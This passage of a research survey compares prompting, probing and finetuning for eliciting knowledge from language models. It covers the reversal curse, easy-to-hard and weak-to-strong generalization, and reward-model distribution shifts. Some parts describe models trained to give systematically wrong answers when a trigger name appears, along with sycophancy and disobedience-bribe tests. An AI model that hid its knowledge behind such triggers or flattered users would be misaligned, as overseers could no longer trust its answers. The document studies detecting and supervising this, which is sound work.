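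Dai and colleagues then copied a model's activations for the first item in the question from one layer to another. Accuracy rose to between 18% and 54% with the best choice of layers. These figures are upper limits, because they chose the layers by checking which ones gave correct answers. They conclude that the facts are in the weights but do not reach the layers that combine them. This is plausible, but copying activations from a late layer to an earlier one also gives the model more computation, which could account for some of the gain.

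### Adding inferences to the training data

Since models can infer so much from documents in a prompt, Lampinen and colleagues had a model write out the inferences and added them to the finetuning data. They did this in two ways:

- Local augmentation takes one sentence at a time and produces rephrasings and reversals. From "trillips are taller than zax", it produces "zax are shorter than trillips".
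- Global augmentation puts the whole dataset in the prompt and asks what follows from one document when combined with the rest.

Finetuning on the enlarged dataset nearly matched in-context learning on the celebrities, and in many cases beat it on the larger body of knowledge. Finetuning worked better when each sentence was a separate training example. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a rephrased fact is easy to predict when the same document has already stated it, so the model learns little from the rephrasing.

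Park similarly narrowed the gap by finetuning models on questions and answers the models had generated from the news stories. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) used a more mechanical method. They trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping units such as names intact.

None of these methods adds outside information about the facts, so their success suggests that the models are capable of the inferences. But the methods may not improve how models learn. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that augmentation helps with reversals mainly by putting the answers to the test questions into the training data. To check, they taught the model a second body of knowledge without augmenting it. Augmenting the first body gave no measurable improvement on the second, so augmentation has to cover every document whose consequences matter.

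The identity bridge is meant to work without reversed facts. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, finetuned Llama-3.2-1B on 100 invented marriages. Their training data had three kinds of question:

- "The name of Alice's husband is?" Bob. (repeated six times)
- "The wife of Alice's husband is?" Alice.
- "The name of Bob is?" Bob.

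The model then answered about half of the questions like "The wife of Bob is?", but almost none after training only on who each woman's husband was. Ma and colleagues also prove that a one-layer transformer can reverse facts with this kind of data, if it already represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband".

The result undermines the claim that ordinary next-token training can never produce a reversal, but the method is fragile. A simpler version of the data, with "The name of Alice is?" and the answer "Alice", did not work at all. Accuracy was nearly 100% when each name was a single token and 10% when it was three tokens. It also ranged from 12% to 55% depending on weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small. "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" is a tautology, but it trains the model to produce "Alice" after a phrase it has learned to associate with Bob, which is close to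 training on the reversed fact. Someone also has to write such a sentence for each kind of relation.

### Reasoning before answering

A model can also make the inference when it answers a question. Chaudhry and colleagues first finetuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts, then gave it a few examples of useful reasoning and used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. On syllogisms, the model did about as well as the same model with all the documents in its prompt. Reasoning also worked on the second body of knowledge, where augmentation had not helped.

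Reasoning worked well on reversals when the model could reach the answer by combining other facts. On strict reversals, where it could not, performance with reasoning stayed far below that of in-context learning.

In one successful attempt, the model was asked which celebrity was a free-diver who swam with a mythical Kraken. It listed names from the dataset, recalled each person's description, and rejected those that did not fit. Each recall went from name to description, the direction used in training, so the model never had to reverse a fact. This works only if the model lists the right name and recalls its description correctly. The dataset had 120 names, and the same search would be much harder among all the people a model has learned about.

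These results fit the view that training stores facts in one direction, but they also show that some apparent failures of inference come from too little computation before the answer. In Calderon and colleagues' study, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly, with some of the largest gains on reverse questions. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that reasoning also improves answers to simple factual questions that require no inference, partly because the extra tokens give the model more computation and partly because recalling related facts makes the right one easier to recall.

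### Training in both directions

If the training objective causes the failure, models trained to fill in blanks should do better, because they learn to predict words from the text on both sides, and they often do. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which is trained this way, scored about 80% on producing descriptions from names, while Llama scored 0%.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined what such training changes inside a model. The researchers finetuned BERT to fill in blanks, and trained Gemma 3 4B to reproduce sentences after reading copies with words missing. BERT reversed 86% of held-out celebrity facts that had appeared in only one order, and Gemma reversed 45%. When the researchers never blanked out the names that the test would ask for, both scores fell to 0%. The models could reverse a fact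 only if they had been trained to predict the name from the description.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the activations for each fact and its reverse, and found that they were far apart. Given the change in activations from one fact to another, a linear probe could not tell whether the second was the reverse of the first or one of certain other facts. In Gemma, the probe could not even distinguish the reverse from unrelated facts. The researchers conclude that the models store two separate entries, not one fact that works in both directions. However, a linear probe could have missed a nonlinear link between the entries.

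Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, studied language models that generate text by filling in blanks in any order. Training on "A is B" can include filling the blank in "___ is B", but the reverse question, "B is ___", has the blank at the other end. In a one-layer model, B adds αY to the score for A, where Y is the learned association from B to A and α is the attention from the blank to B. Only α depends on position, so training on "___ is B" increases the same Y that the model uses for "B is ___".

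The two studies suggest that the direction of prediction matters more than word order. A model can learn to recall A from B by reading "A is B", provided that training makes it predict A from B. Ordinary next-token training never requires this, so the objective is one cause of the reversal curse. Changing the objective does not remove the curse completely. *DiffER* (2026) found that diffusion language models remain susceptible, partly because their training data still favour one direction and because blanks can split a name into fragments.

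### Claims about models and claims about finetuning

The claim that language models cannot infer "B is A" from "A is B" is an artifact of the method, because the same models make the inference when the documents are in their prompts. So is the claim that they cannot combine two newly learned facts in a syllogism, at least for models as capable as Gemini 1.5 Flash. Both claims are about models that were finetuned on plain documents and then asked for an immediate answer. Failure on the category test more likely reflects a limit of the model, since Gemini 1.5 Flash found the test difficult whether the documents were in its prompt or its training data. But Gemini 2.5 Flash did much better on some of the questions after learning to reason.

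A model that learns an isolated fact in one order, through next-token prediction, usually cannot produce it in the other order when asked an open question. This narrower claim has held up well across GPT-3, Llama and Gemini, and with both full finetuning and prompt tuning. Berglund and colleagues also cite Allen-Zhu and Li, who found the same failure in models trained from scratch, so it isn't specific to finetuning.

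The claim is about what a model can retrieve from its weights. A system that can look up its documents may not need to retrieve facts that way. *Latent learning* (2025) proposes such a system, which brings past experiences back into the model's context when they are relevant to a new question.

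## Easy examples and weak labels: a finding tested with prompts, probes and finetuning

Hase and colleagues found that a language model adapted on easy questions does almost as well on hard ones as a model adapted on hard questions. They used several elicitation methods to check that this didn't depend on how they had adapted the model, whereas researchers usually compare methods to learn which works better. The finding held for prompting and mostly held for QLoRA. A later study that used only full finetuning found much less transfer, but it differs in so many other ways that the method may not be the reason.

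People can label easy questions cheaply and correctly, but hard questions need experts, and on some physics problems even people with PhDs get up to 40% wrong. If labels on easy questions are enough, developers could train AI systems for work that nobody can reliably check.

### Four datasets and three methods

Most of the experiments used Llama-2-70b, a model with no training to follow instructions, and four datasets:

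- ARC, science questions for grades 3 to 8
- MMLU-STEM-5, high-school and college questions in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry and computer science
- StrategyQA, yes-or-no trivia that requires combining several facts
- GSM8K, grade-school mathematics problems told as short stories

Hase and colleagues measured hardness in seven ways, although no dataset had all seven. Six were human measures: grade level, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required, the number of reasoning steps, and the lengths of the question and the answer. The seventh was how badly four smaller models predicted the answer. Questions that were hard by one measure were often not hard by another, but Llama's accuracy fell as hardness rose by nearly every measure.

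Prompts contained 8 or 10 examples. The probes and QLoRA used 160 training examples, because there were only 603 college questions and most were needed for testing. The table gives accuracy when the training and test questions came from all levels of difficulty. On StrategyQA and GSM8K, the few-shot prompts and the QLoRA training data included written-out reasoning.

| Dataset | Zero-shot prompt | Few-shot prompt | Linear probe | QLoRA |
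|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 85.9% | 91.8% | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| MMLU-STEM-5 | 48.3% | 56.8% | 53.0% | 52.8% |
| StrategyQA | 62.4% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 75.1% |
| GSM8K | 4.8% | 56.2% | – | 52.6% |

Prompting Llama with eight or ten examples worked better than training a probe or finetuning with QLoRA on 160 examples, except on StrategyQA, where QLoRA worked best. GSM8K has no probe result because its questions don't come with answer options for a probe to score.

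### Supervision Gap Recovered

To measure how well easy examples work, Hase and colleagues test each model on hard questions only and calculate

Supervision Gap Recovered = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

Easy and Hard are the model's accuracy after adapting on easy or hard questions, and Unsupervised is its accuracy with a zero-shot prompt. If a model scores 50% zero-shot, 58% with easy examples and 60% with hard ones, the easy examples recover 8 of the 10 points gained with hard ones, or 80%. A result of 100% means easy examples work as well as hard ones, and 0% means they give no improvement over the zero-shot prompt.

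The measure becomes unstable when hard examples don't help much. Suppose a probe scores 51% after training on easy questions and 52% after training on hard ones, so easy training recovers 50%. On a 600-question test, one point is six questions. If the easy-trained probe had answered six more correctly, it would have recovered 100%, and with six fewer it would have recovered nothing. The same six questions would have changed the first example's result by only 10 percentage points.

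On MMLU, few-shot prompting scored 8.5 points above zero-shot, while the probe scored 4.7 points above it and QLoRA 4.5. These figures cover all levels of difficulty, but if the gaps on hard questions are similar to these, a one-point error would change the recovery for the probe or QLoRA almost twice as much as for prompting.

The baseline is also a zero-shot prompt for every method, so a probe's recovery includes any gain from switching from a prompt to a probe. If that switch adds 10 points regardless of the training questions, and training on hard questions adds 2 more, then training on easy questions recovers 10 of the 12 points, or 83%, but neither of the 2 points that depend on difficulty.

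### Recovery under each method

With prompting, easy examples recovered between 72% and 100% of the gap:

| Dataset | Measure of hardness | Gap recovered | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Grade level | 96% | 86% to 106% |
| ARC | Expert rating | 98% | 62% to 134% |
| ARC | Kind of thinking | 100% | 80% to 120% |
| MMLU-STEM-5 | High school or college | 97% | 38% to 156% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning steps | 79% | 19% to 139% |
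| StrategyQA | Reasoning steps | 72% | −21% to 165% |

The ARC results are convincing, especially for grade level. On StrategyQA, the interval includes both no recovery and complete recovery. The p-value for MMLU and StrategyQA is 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold, although Hase and colleagues describe the results as statistically significant.

With QLoRA, recovery was again between 70% and 100% on ARC, MMLU and StrategyQA, but it was lower on GSM8K. Hase and colleagues reply that training on easy GSM8K problems works as well as training on hard ones when the test covers all levels of difficulty. But that result comes from prompting, and a test that includes easy problems favours training on easy problems, so it doesn't show that QLoRA finetuning on easy problems generalizes to hard ones.

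The evidence for probes is weaker. Hase and colleagues report that recovery varies somewhat by method and stays high for prompting and QLoRA, "the two most effective training methods". Yet they tested their practical advice, that easy data can be the better purchase, only with probes. They assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, trained probes on 10 to 320 examples, and found that easy data usually gave higher accuracy on hard questions for the same budget. Easy data also did better on MMLU when 10% of easy labels and 20% of hard labels were wrong. These experiments don't show whether the advice also holds for prompting or finetuning.

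Transfer fell under all three methods as the difference in difficulty between training and test questions grew. In the prompting experiments, 8th-grade science questions recovered 74% of the gap on college questions, and 3rd-grade questions recovered 57%. High-school questions had recovered 97%, but the drop from there to 74% may be partly due to a change of dataset, because the 8th-grade questions came from ARC and the college questions from MMLU. The 3rd-grade questions also came from ARC, so a change of dataset can't explain the further drop to 57%.

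Hase and colleagues think easy examples elicit knowledge the model already has, in a way that hardly depends on difficulty. The examples might instead only show the model what an answer should look like. To test this, the researchers wrote correctly formatted prompts with trivial questions, such as "What do we use to wash dishes?" In three of four comparisons, the best prompt was significantly better than the others, so the content of the examples mattered as well as the format. But that means their difficulty can matter too. On StrategyQA without written-out reasoning, hard examples didn't help Llama at all.

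### Ten levels of difficulty

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a much less hopeful conclusion. They let models decide what is difficult, using the results of between 4,354 and 5,870 language models on each of six datasets. From these they estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty β for each question, so that the chance of a correct answer is

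P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A model with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty −1, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 12% chance at difficulty 3. Educational testers use the same formula to compare students who have taken different exams.

The researchers sorted each dataset into ten equal bins from easiest to hardest. They finetuned all the weights of a model on one bin, tested it on the other nine, and repeated this for every bin. They used seven instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

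Models improved most on bins of questions close in difficulty to those they had trained on. The improvement shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and in some cases accuracy fell below the zero-shot score. After training on the easiest bin of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the largest Qwen model did well on other easy bins, but its accuracy dropped quickly from the middle of the difficulty range. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions made the same model worse on easy ones. On GSM8K, the Qwen models showed moderate transfer and the Llama models hardly any.

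### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies have little in common apart from the question:

| | Hase and colleagues | Kordi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of difficulty | Mostly human | Results of thousands of models |
| Levels | Two or three | Ten |
| Score | Share of the gap recovered | Change from zero-shot accuracy |
| Models | Mostly without instruction tuning, 7 to 72 billion parameters | Instruction-tuned, 1 to 14 billion parameters |
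| Methods | Prompting, probing, QLoRA | Full finetuning |

The same results can support opposite findings depending on the score used. Suppose a model scores 80% zero-shot and 81% after training on either easy or hard questions. Easy training looks as good as hard training if the score is the share of the gap recovered between zero-shot and hard-trained accuracy (100%), but shows almost no generalization if the score is the change from zero-shot accuracy (one point). ARC may be such a case, because Kordi and colleagues found changes close to zero there whichever bins they used for training and testing.

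Kordi and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to how the studies measure difficulty. Their difficulty ranking hardly correlates with most human measures. For example, their hardest bin includes a 3rd-grade ARC question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. Both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B get it wrong. A set of questions that people find hard will therefore contain many that models find easy, which makes transfer look better than it is. The argument is good, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues also got high recovery with their model-based measure. That measure used only four models and a coarser split, so it may have missed some of the effect.

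Instruction tuning could matter too, because these models have already learned to answer questions. Finetuning therefore has less ability left to elicit and can do more damage. When Kordi and colleagues finetuned models on the solutions supplied with MATH, a set of competition problems, every model did significantly worse than zero-shot, so they switched to correct solutions written by Qwen and Llama models. The style of the training text can thus push a model below its zero-shot score, even when the difficulty of the problems stays the same.

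The remaining possible explanation is the elicitation method. Full finetuning changes more of the model than QLoRA does, and these runs were also longer. With five epochs and batches of eight, training on one MMLU-Pro bin takes about 750 weight updates, whereas Hase and colleagues usually made 12. Longer training could fit a model to patterns specific to one difficulty level instead of eliciting something general. The weaker QLoRA result on GSM8K fits this explanation, but it comes from a single dataset.

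Studies that share a method also disagree. Fu and colleagues, whom Hase and colleagues cite, found that complex examples in the prompt worked better than simple ones for GPT-3 on both StrategyQA and GSM8K. A difference in method can't explain a disagreement between two sets of prompting results. Measuring how much the method matters would require running prompts and probes on the same ten bins with the same models. This would be fairly easy, since even the smallest bins hold about 75 questions, far more than a few-shot prompt needs.

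### Mathematics problems and chess puzzles

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, come closer to such a test, because they applied both prompting and full finetuning to the same models. They used two sizes of Llemma, a language model with extra pretraining on mathematics, and the MATH problems, which come in five levels. They counted levels 1 to 3 as easy. They took worked solutions from two collections, PRM800K and MetaMath, and tested every model on the same 500 problems:

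| Model and solutions | Prompting, all levels | Prompting, easy only | Finetuning, all levels | Finetuning, easy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, PRM800K | 12.8% | 14.0% | 20.6% | 19.8% |
| 7B, MetaMath | 16.4% | 14.2% | 31.4% | 30.0% |
| 34B, PRM800K | 18.6% | 18.2% | 25.6% | 24.8% |
| 34B, MetaMath | 20.6% | 19.8% | 35.4% | 32.2% |

Finetuning scored 6 to 16 points higher than prompting. But leaving out the hard problems lowered scores by an average of only 0.6 points with prompting and 1.6 with finetuning. The drop on hard problems alone could be nearly twice as large, because the test covers all five difficulty levels and only a little over half of MATH problems are hard. Even so, these results show that full finetuning doesn't by itself prevent transfer from easy problems to hard ones.

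Training on easy examples did fail to transfer to hard ones in chess. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, finetuned models from the GPT-4 family on chess puzzles. They measured each puzzle's difficulty by its Elo rating, which rises when human players fail to solve the puzzle and falls when they succeed. After training on easy puzzles, the models did better than zero-shot on the full test set, but on puzzles rated 2000 or above they did no better than zero-shot, and sometimes slightly worse.

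This resembles the pattern across the ten bins, although the models had no instruction tuning and the measure of difficulty was human. Limited transfer can therefore occur under these conditions too. Both studies used full finetuning, but both also scored results against zero-shot accuracy. The GPT-4 models were also pretrained on many chess games, which made their zero-shot score hard to beat.

### Solving problems and judging solutions

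The task researchers give a model can matter as much as the method they use to adapt it. Sun and colleagues suspected that judging a solution is easier than writing one, so a model trained to judge solutions to easy problems would generalize better to hard problems than one trained to write them. To judge solutions, they used reward models, which assign each solution a score. Some reward models use a frozen model's activations, but Sun and colleagues finetuned theirs on problems from levels 1 to 3. They then had a generator write many solutions to each test problem and used the reward model's scores to choose an answer.

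This clearly improved accuracy on hard problems. The 34B model reached 52.5% on the whole test when the reward model chose among 1,024 solutions, compared with 43% to 46% for a simple majority vote among 256 solutions from generators trained on easy problems. Some of the improvement could come from the larger number of solutions, but Sun and colleagues found that reward models helped even when the number was the same.

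They then trained the generator by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for solutions that the reward models scored highly. The resulting generator could outperform one finetuned on human-supervised solutions from every level. Sun and colleagues therefore decided against using a gap-recovery measure, since such measures treat training on hard data as the ceiling, and a model that passes it would recover more than 100% of the gap.

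### Labels from a weaker model

Easy labels are correct but cover only part of the task. Burns and colleagues mainly studied the opposite problem, in which labels cover the whole task but some are wrong. They wanted to know whether people could supervise an AI system more capable than they are, and used a small model in place of the people. The procedure has three steps:

1. Finetune a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels for half the dataset, then have it label the other half.
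2. Finetune a large model, the strong student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. Finetune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to estimate the best it could do.

They then calculate

Performance Gap Recovered = (Student − Supervisor) / (Ceiling − Supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student recovers 50% of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. A student that copied every one of the supervisor's errors would recover none of it. Burns and colleagues use the term "weak-to-strong generalization" for cases where a student does better than its supervisor.

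This formula is like Supervision Gap Recovered but uses a different baseline. Suppose the large model in the example would have scored 72% with a zero-shot prompt. Training on weak labels would then have lowered its score to 70%, yet it would still recover 50% of the performance gap. With the zero-shot score as the baseline, it would recover (70 − 72)/(80 − 72), or −25%. Hase and colleagues chose their baseline for this reason. In practice, some of the chess students trained by much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model zero-shot.

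With full finetuning, students almost always outperformed their supervisors, but by very different amounts:

| Task | Performance gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

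For the language datasets, Burns and colleagues changed the training loss by replacing the supervisor's label with a weighted average of that label and the student's own answer. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.9, which counts as a definite yes, or 1. With three-quarters of the weight on the student's answer, the new target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student trains towards "yes" even though the supervisor's label favoured "no". For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this change raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. Both figures come from finetuning the same model on the same labels, so neither is a fixed property of the model.

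### Weak labels with probes, prompts and LoRA

Burns and colleagues repeated the experiment with linear probes for both the supervisor and the student. They describe the results as qualitatively similar to those from finetuning, although finetuning was more accurate. Because of this similarity, they tried out ideas on probes first, and the mixed-label loss showed its first promise in those trials.

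Both methods also showed that a student outperforms its supervisor only if the supervisor's errors are hard to copy. In a probe experiment by Burns and colleagues, the supervisor used only some of the student's features, so the student could copy it exactly and did hardly better than it. When the labels instead had the same number of random errors, the student did much better than its labels. For finetuning, the researchers made copying easy by writing the supervisor's answer into each input, and the average recovery fell from about 20% to 0.2%.

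The accuracy of probes and finetuning differed much more. On a subset of the language datasets, using the large model:

| What trains | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on correct labels | 72% |
| Finetuning on weak labels, then a probe on correct labels | 78% |
| Finetuning on correct labels | 82% |

The probe in the first row missed information that the model could use after finetuning. In the second row, finetuning on partly wrong labels made the right answers easier for a probe to find, closing 60% of the gap. So a probe on a finetuned model can't show what was linearly decodable in the pretrained one, even if the finetuning labels were poor. All these probes used the last layer, and probes on a middle layer might have done better.

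Weak labels also worked for image networks. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that scored 56.6%, to label pictures for probes on two networks that had never seen a class label:

| Student network | Student | Ceiling | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

The ViT student was more accurate but recovered a smaller share because its ceiling was higher. Someone who compared only the shares would pick the less accurate classifier.

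Burns and colleagues tested prompting on seven of the language datasets, putting five examples with weak labels in the prompt. Small prompted students did worse than finetuned ones. The largest did about as well or better, though finetuning with the mixed-label loss was generally best. Which method generalizes better from weak labels therefore depends on model size, as it did for grammar. Weak labels gave lower accuracy than correct ones in prompts too, so the problem isn't specific to training. They suspect that prompting benefits more than finetuning when a model has seen similar tasks in pretraining, but they did not test this.

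Burns and colleagues found no improvement over full finetuning from LoRA at any rank they tried, or from probe-then-finetune, which had worked well for image classifiers. These experiments were preliminary and not carefully tuned. Probe-then-finetune also had less room to help here, because they built the head from the model's existing output weights for the tokens "0" and "1" instead of initializing it randomly.

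Later work suggests why probes and finetuning might give similar patterns. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of checkpoints from the pretraining of the Pythia and OLMo models. Weak-to-strong generalization was absent early in pretraining, then appeared fairly abruptly. Its strength correlated with how far the model represented concepts as linear directions in its activations. If finetuning relies on the same directions that a probe reads, both methods should succeed and fail together. But many things improve during pretraining, so the correlation alone doesn't show that linear directions are the cause.

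### Models trained to give wrong answers on cue

The training method can also affect what a probe later finds in a model. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues finetuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In addition problems, for example, the model learns to accept a sum whose first digit is one too high when the name is "Bob". The researchers trained probes on easy questions with Alice's name, then tested whether the probes could identify the correct answers to hard questions with Bob's name.

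They adapted Performance Gap Recovered to this test, using AUC to measure how well a probe ranks true statements above false ones. The floor is the AUC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling is that of a probe trained on correct answers with Alice's name. Most of the models were trained with rank-8 LoRA, and the researchers fully finetuned another set for comparison:

| Probe | LoRA-trained models | Fully finetuned models |
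|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Difference between averages on contrast pairs | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| CRC (finds its direction without labels) | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| CCS (finds its direction without labels) | 0.53 | 0.58 |

A contrast pair is a question written twice, once with each of its two possible answers, so these probes can compare two sets of activations.

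Six of the seven probes recovered more from the LoRA-trained models than from the fully finetuned ones. Mallen and colleagues suggest that LoRA restrains training, which may leave more of the model's original knowledge in a readable form. But the difference is small. For logistic regression, recovery was 0.68 with LoRA (floor 0.53, ceiling 0.87) and 0.63 with full finetuning (floor 0.52, ceiling 0.88), which correspond to AUCs of about 0.76 and 0.75. The claim that LoRA helps is therefore much less certain than the finding that probes can recover much of the truth from these models, which holds under both training methods.

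The experiment also produced an extreme case of the small-denominator problem. On a dataset that asks who wrote a given book, the floor and ceiling both rounded to 0.64, and the share recovered ranged from −1,947% to 538% depending on the probe. Mallen and colleagues avoid this in their overall figures by averaging the AUCs across datasets before calculating the ratio.

The layer made a larger difference than the training method. In the middle layers, probes trained with Alice's name usually still identified correct answers when the name changed to Bob. In later layers, their outputs sometimes matched Bob's errors instead. A researcher who probed only the last layer might conclude that the model no longer represented the truth in Bob's prompts, even though a probe a few layers earlier could still detect it.

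## Truth and answer quality: probes, prompts and finetuned classifiers

Researchers can use a prompt, a probe or finetuning to turn a language model into a classifier that judges whether a statement is true, whether a response follows its instructions, or whether a conversation is dangerous. None of these methods has consistently generalized best to new kinds of input. A probe ranked first on one benchmark, but nearly all of its lead over LoRA came from two of fifteen tests, and large prompted models later did better than probes on a different task. The prompt surrounding the text also affects what a probe finds.

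### Sixty-nine distribution shifts

Clymer and colleagues turned LLaMA-30B into a reward model that picks which of two responses better follows an instruction. For each of 69 pairs of datasets, they adapted the model on one dataset and tested it on the other. In some pairs, the test data are merely distant from the training data. For example, a model finetuned to judge Python programming answers was 84% accurate on US history questions. Other pairs test for a particular mistake. In one, the responder is offered $100 to disobey the instruction, and finetuned models often preferred the disobedient response. In another, the better response is always the shorter one in training and the longer one in the test.

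GENIES compared seven methods: few-shot prompting, LoRA, prompt tuning and four kinds of probe. The few-shot method puts five examples of good responses in the prompt, then picks the test response with the higher average log-probability per token. The zero-shot baseline does the same without the examples. Neither asks the model which response is better. In the grammar studies, asking a model for a judgment and measuring its probabilities often gave different results, so GENIES can't show how well the models would have done if asked directly.

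The probe that did best uses a mean-difference direction on the activations of attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between tokens. For each head, Clymer and colleagues take the activations at the last token of each training response and calculate d, the average for good responses minus the average for bad ones. Li and Kim used a similar method for grammar.

To compare two new responses with activations h₁ and h₂, the method computes the cosine similarity between h₁ − h₂ and d. It averages this over the 48 heads that best separate good from bad responses in the training data, and picks the first response if the average is positive.

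Because d isn't adjusted to reduce errors, it may rely less on shortcuts. Suppose that in the training data, one entry of the activation tracks quality and averages 2 for good responses and 0 for bad ones, but the two groups overlap a lot. Another entry tracks brevity and is always 0.6 for good responses and 0.4 for bad ones. The mean difference is (2, 0.2), which gives quality ten times the weight of brevity. A classifier trained to minimize errors can reach 100% accuracy in training by using brevity alone, and it will then fail when the longer response is better.

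### Differential elicitation

Clymer and colleagues score each method by its

differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T

S is the method's accuracy on the test data after adapting on the training data. Z is the zero-shot accuracy on the same test data, and T is an estimate of what the model is capable of, obtained by training it directly on the target data.

For example, LoRA training on programming questions gave 58.8% accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people may answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Zero-shot accuracy was 40.7% and T was 93.9%, so the score is (58.8 − 40.7)/93.9, or 19%. Even a method that matched T would score only 57%, because the formula subtracts the zero-shot accuracy.

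Dividing by T avoids the small denominators that made gap-recovery scores unstable in the easy-to-hard experiments. But a positive score doesn't mean the classifier works. The same kind of training gave 42.4% accuracy on science questions whose instructions ask for a wrong answer, which is worse than guessing. The score was still 25%, because zero-shot accuracy was 18.4% and T was 95.2%. A coin flip would have scored 33%.

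Clymer and colleagues collected the 15 most challenging shifts into the GENIES benchmark, where the ceiling is about 48%. The first, third and fourth columns of numbers give differential elicitation:

| Method | 15 hardest shifts | In-distribution accuracy | Distant shifts | Targeted shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference direction | 12% | 86% | 7% | 14% |
| LoRA | 4% | 94% | 7% | 9% |
| Few-shot prompting | 1% | 61% | 2% | 0% |
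| Prompt tuning | −1% | 84% | −6% | 9% |
| Random guessing | −1% | 50% | −24% | 8% |

LoRA is the most accurate method in-distribution, and the mean-difference direction does best on the hardest shifts. Finetuning and probing compared similarly on image classifiers. The two methods tie on the distant shifts. LoRA scores about the same as random guessing on the targeted shifts. The best method there, at 16%, is a probe that finds its direction without labels, but its in-distribution accuracy is only 53%. A method can evidently do well on the targeted shifts by not learning the shortcut, even if it learns little.

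### How the choice of shifts affects the ranking

Clymer and colleagues chose the 15 shifts partly because standard finetuning generalized poorly on them. This is a sensible way to build a difficult benchmark, but it biases comparisons against finetuning. Suppose method A scores 20%, 10%, 0% and −10% on four shifts, and method B scores 0%, −10%, 20% and 10%, so both average 5%. If a researcher keeps only the two shifts where A did worst, A averages −5% and B averages 15%.

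The distant and targeted shifts together give a less biased comparison. On them, the mean-difference direction leads by 0 and 5 points instead of 8. Even this comparison may slightly favour probes, because earlier failures of finetuned models inspired many of the targeted tests.

The lead on the 15 hardest shifts is also concentrated in very few of them. The scores for individual shifts average 14.5% for the mean-difference direction and 8% for LoRA, which doesn't quite match the reported 12% and 4%, but the gap is similar. Two shifts account for nearly all of it:

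| Shift | Mean-difference direction | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter responses better in training, longer ones in the test | 63% | 0% |
| General instructions to a test of sycophancy (going along with the user's mistakes or opinions) | 23% | −10% |
| Average of the other 13 | 10% | 10% |

On the length shift, random guessing scores 52% because the zero-shot baseline is almost always wrong. LoRA was also almost always wrong, so it had learned to prefer short responses. The mean-difference direction was right about 60% of the time, so it mostly avoided the shortcut but was not very good at recognizing the better response.

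LoRA's failure on the sycophancy test depends on the training data. When Clymer and colleagues used LoRA to train on visual pattern puzzles written out as text, accuracy on the test was 94.4% (a differential elicitation of 44%). Replacing just 6 of 650 training examples with examples from the sycophancy test also raised accuracy greatly. On the length shift, however, the model still preferred short responses even when 10% of its training examples favoured long ones.

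LoRA may have been at a disadvantage for other reasons. It started with a randomly initialized head, which can distort features during finetuning, and none of the seven methods trained a probe first and then finetuned. The learning rate for LLaMA came from an earlier paper rather than a search.

The evidence that mean-difference probes generalize better than LoRA is therefore weak, except perhaps when the training data contain a strong shortcut. The evidence that these shifts are difficult is stronger. Even the mean-difference probes were close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15 shifts, and nearly all the methods tended to do well or badly on the same shifts. The models also seem to have learned something other than instruction-following. Across all 69 shifts, the LoRA model's choices agreed with the zero-shot baseline 70% of the time and with the correct answer only 66%.

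### Probes and prompted verdicts

In later comparisons, researchers did ask models for verdicts. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built classifiers to detect conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B as it processed synthetic conversations, and finetuned all the weights of smaller models on the same data. They tested every classifier on six outside datasets, most of them written by people.

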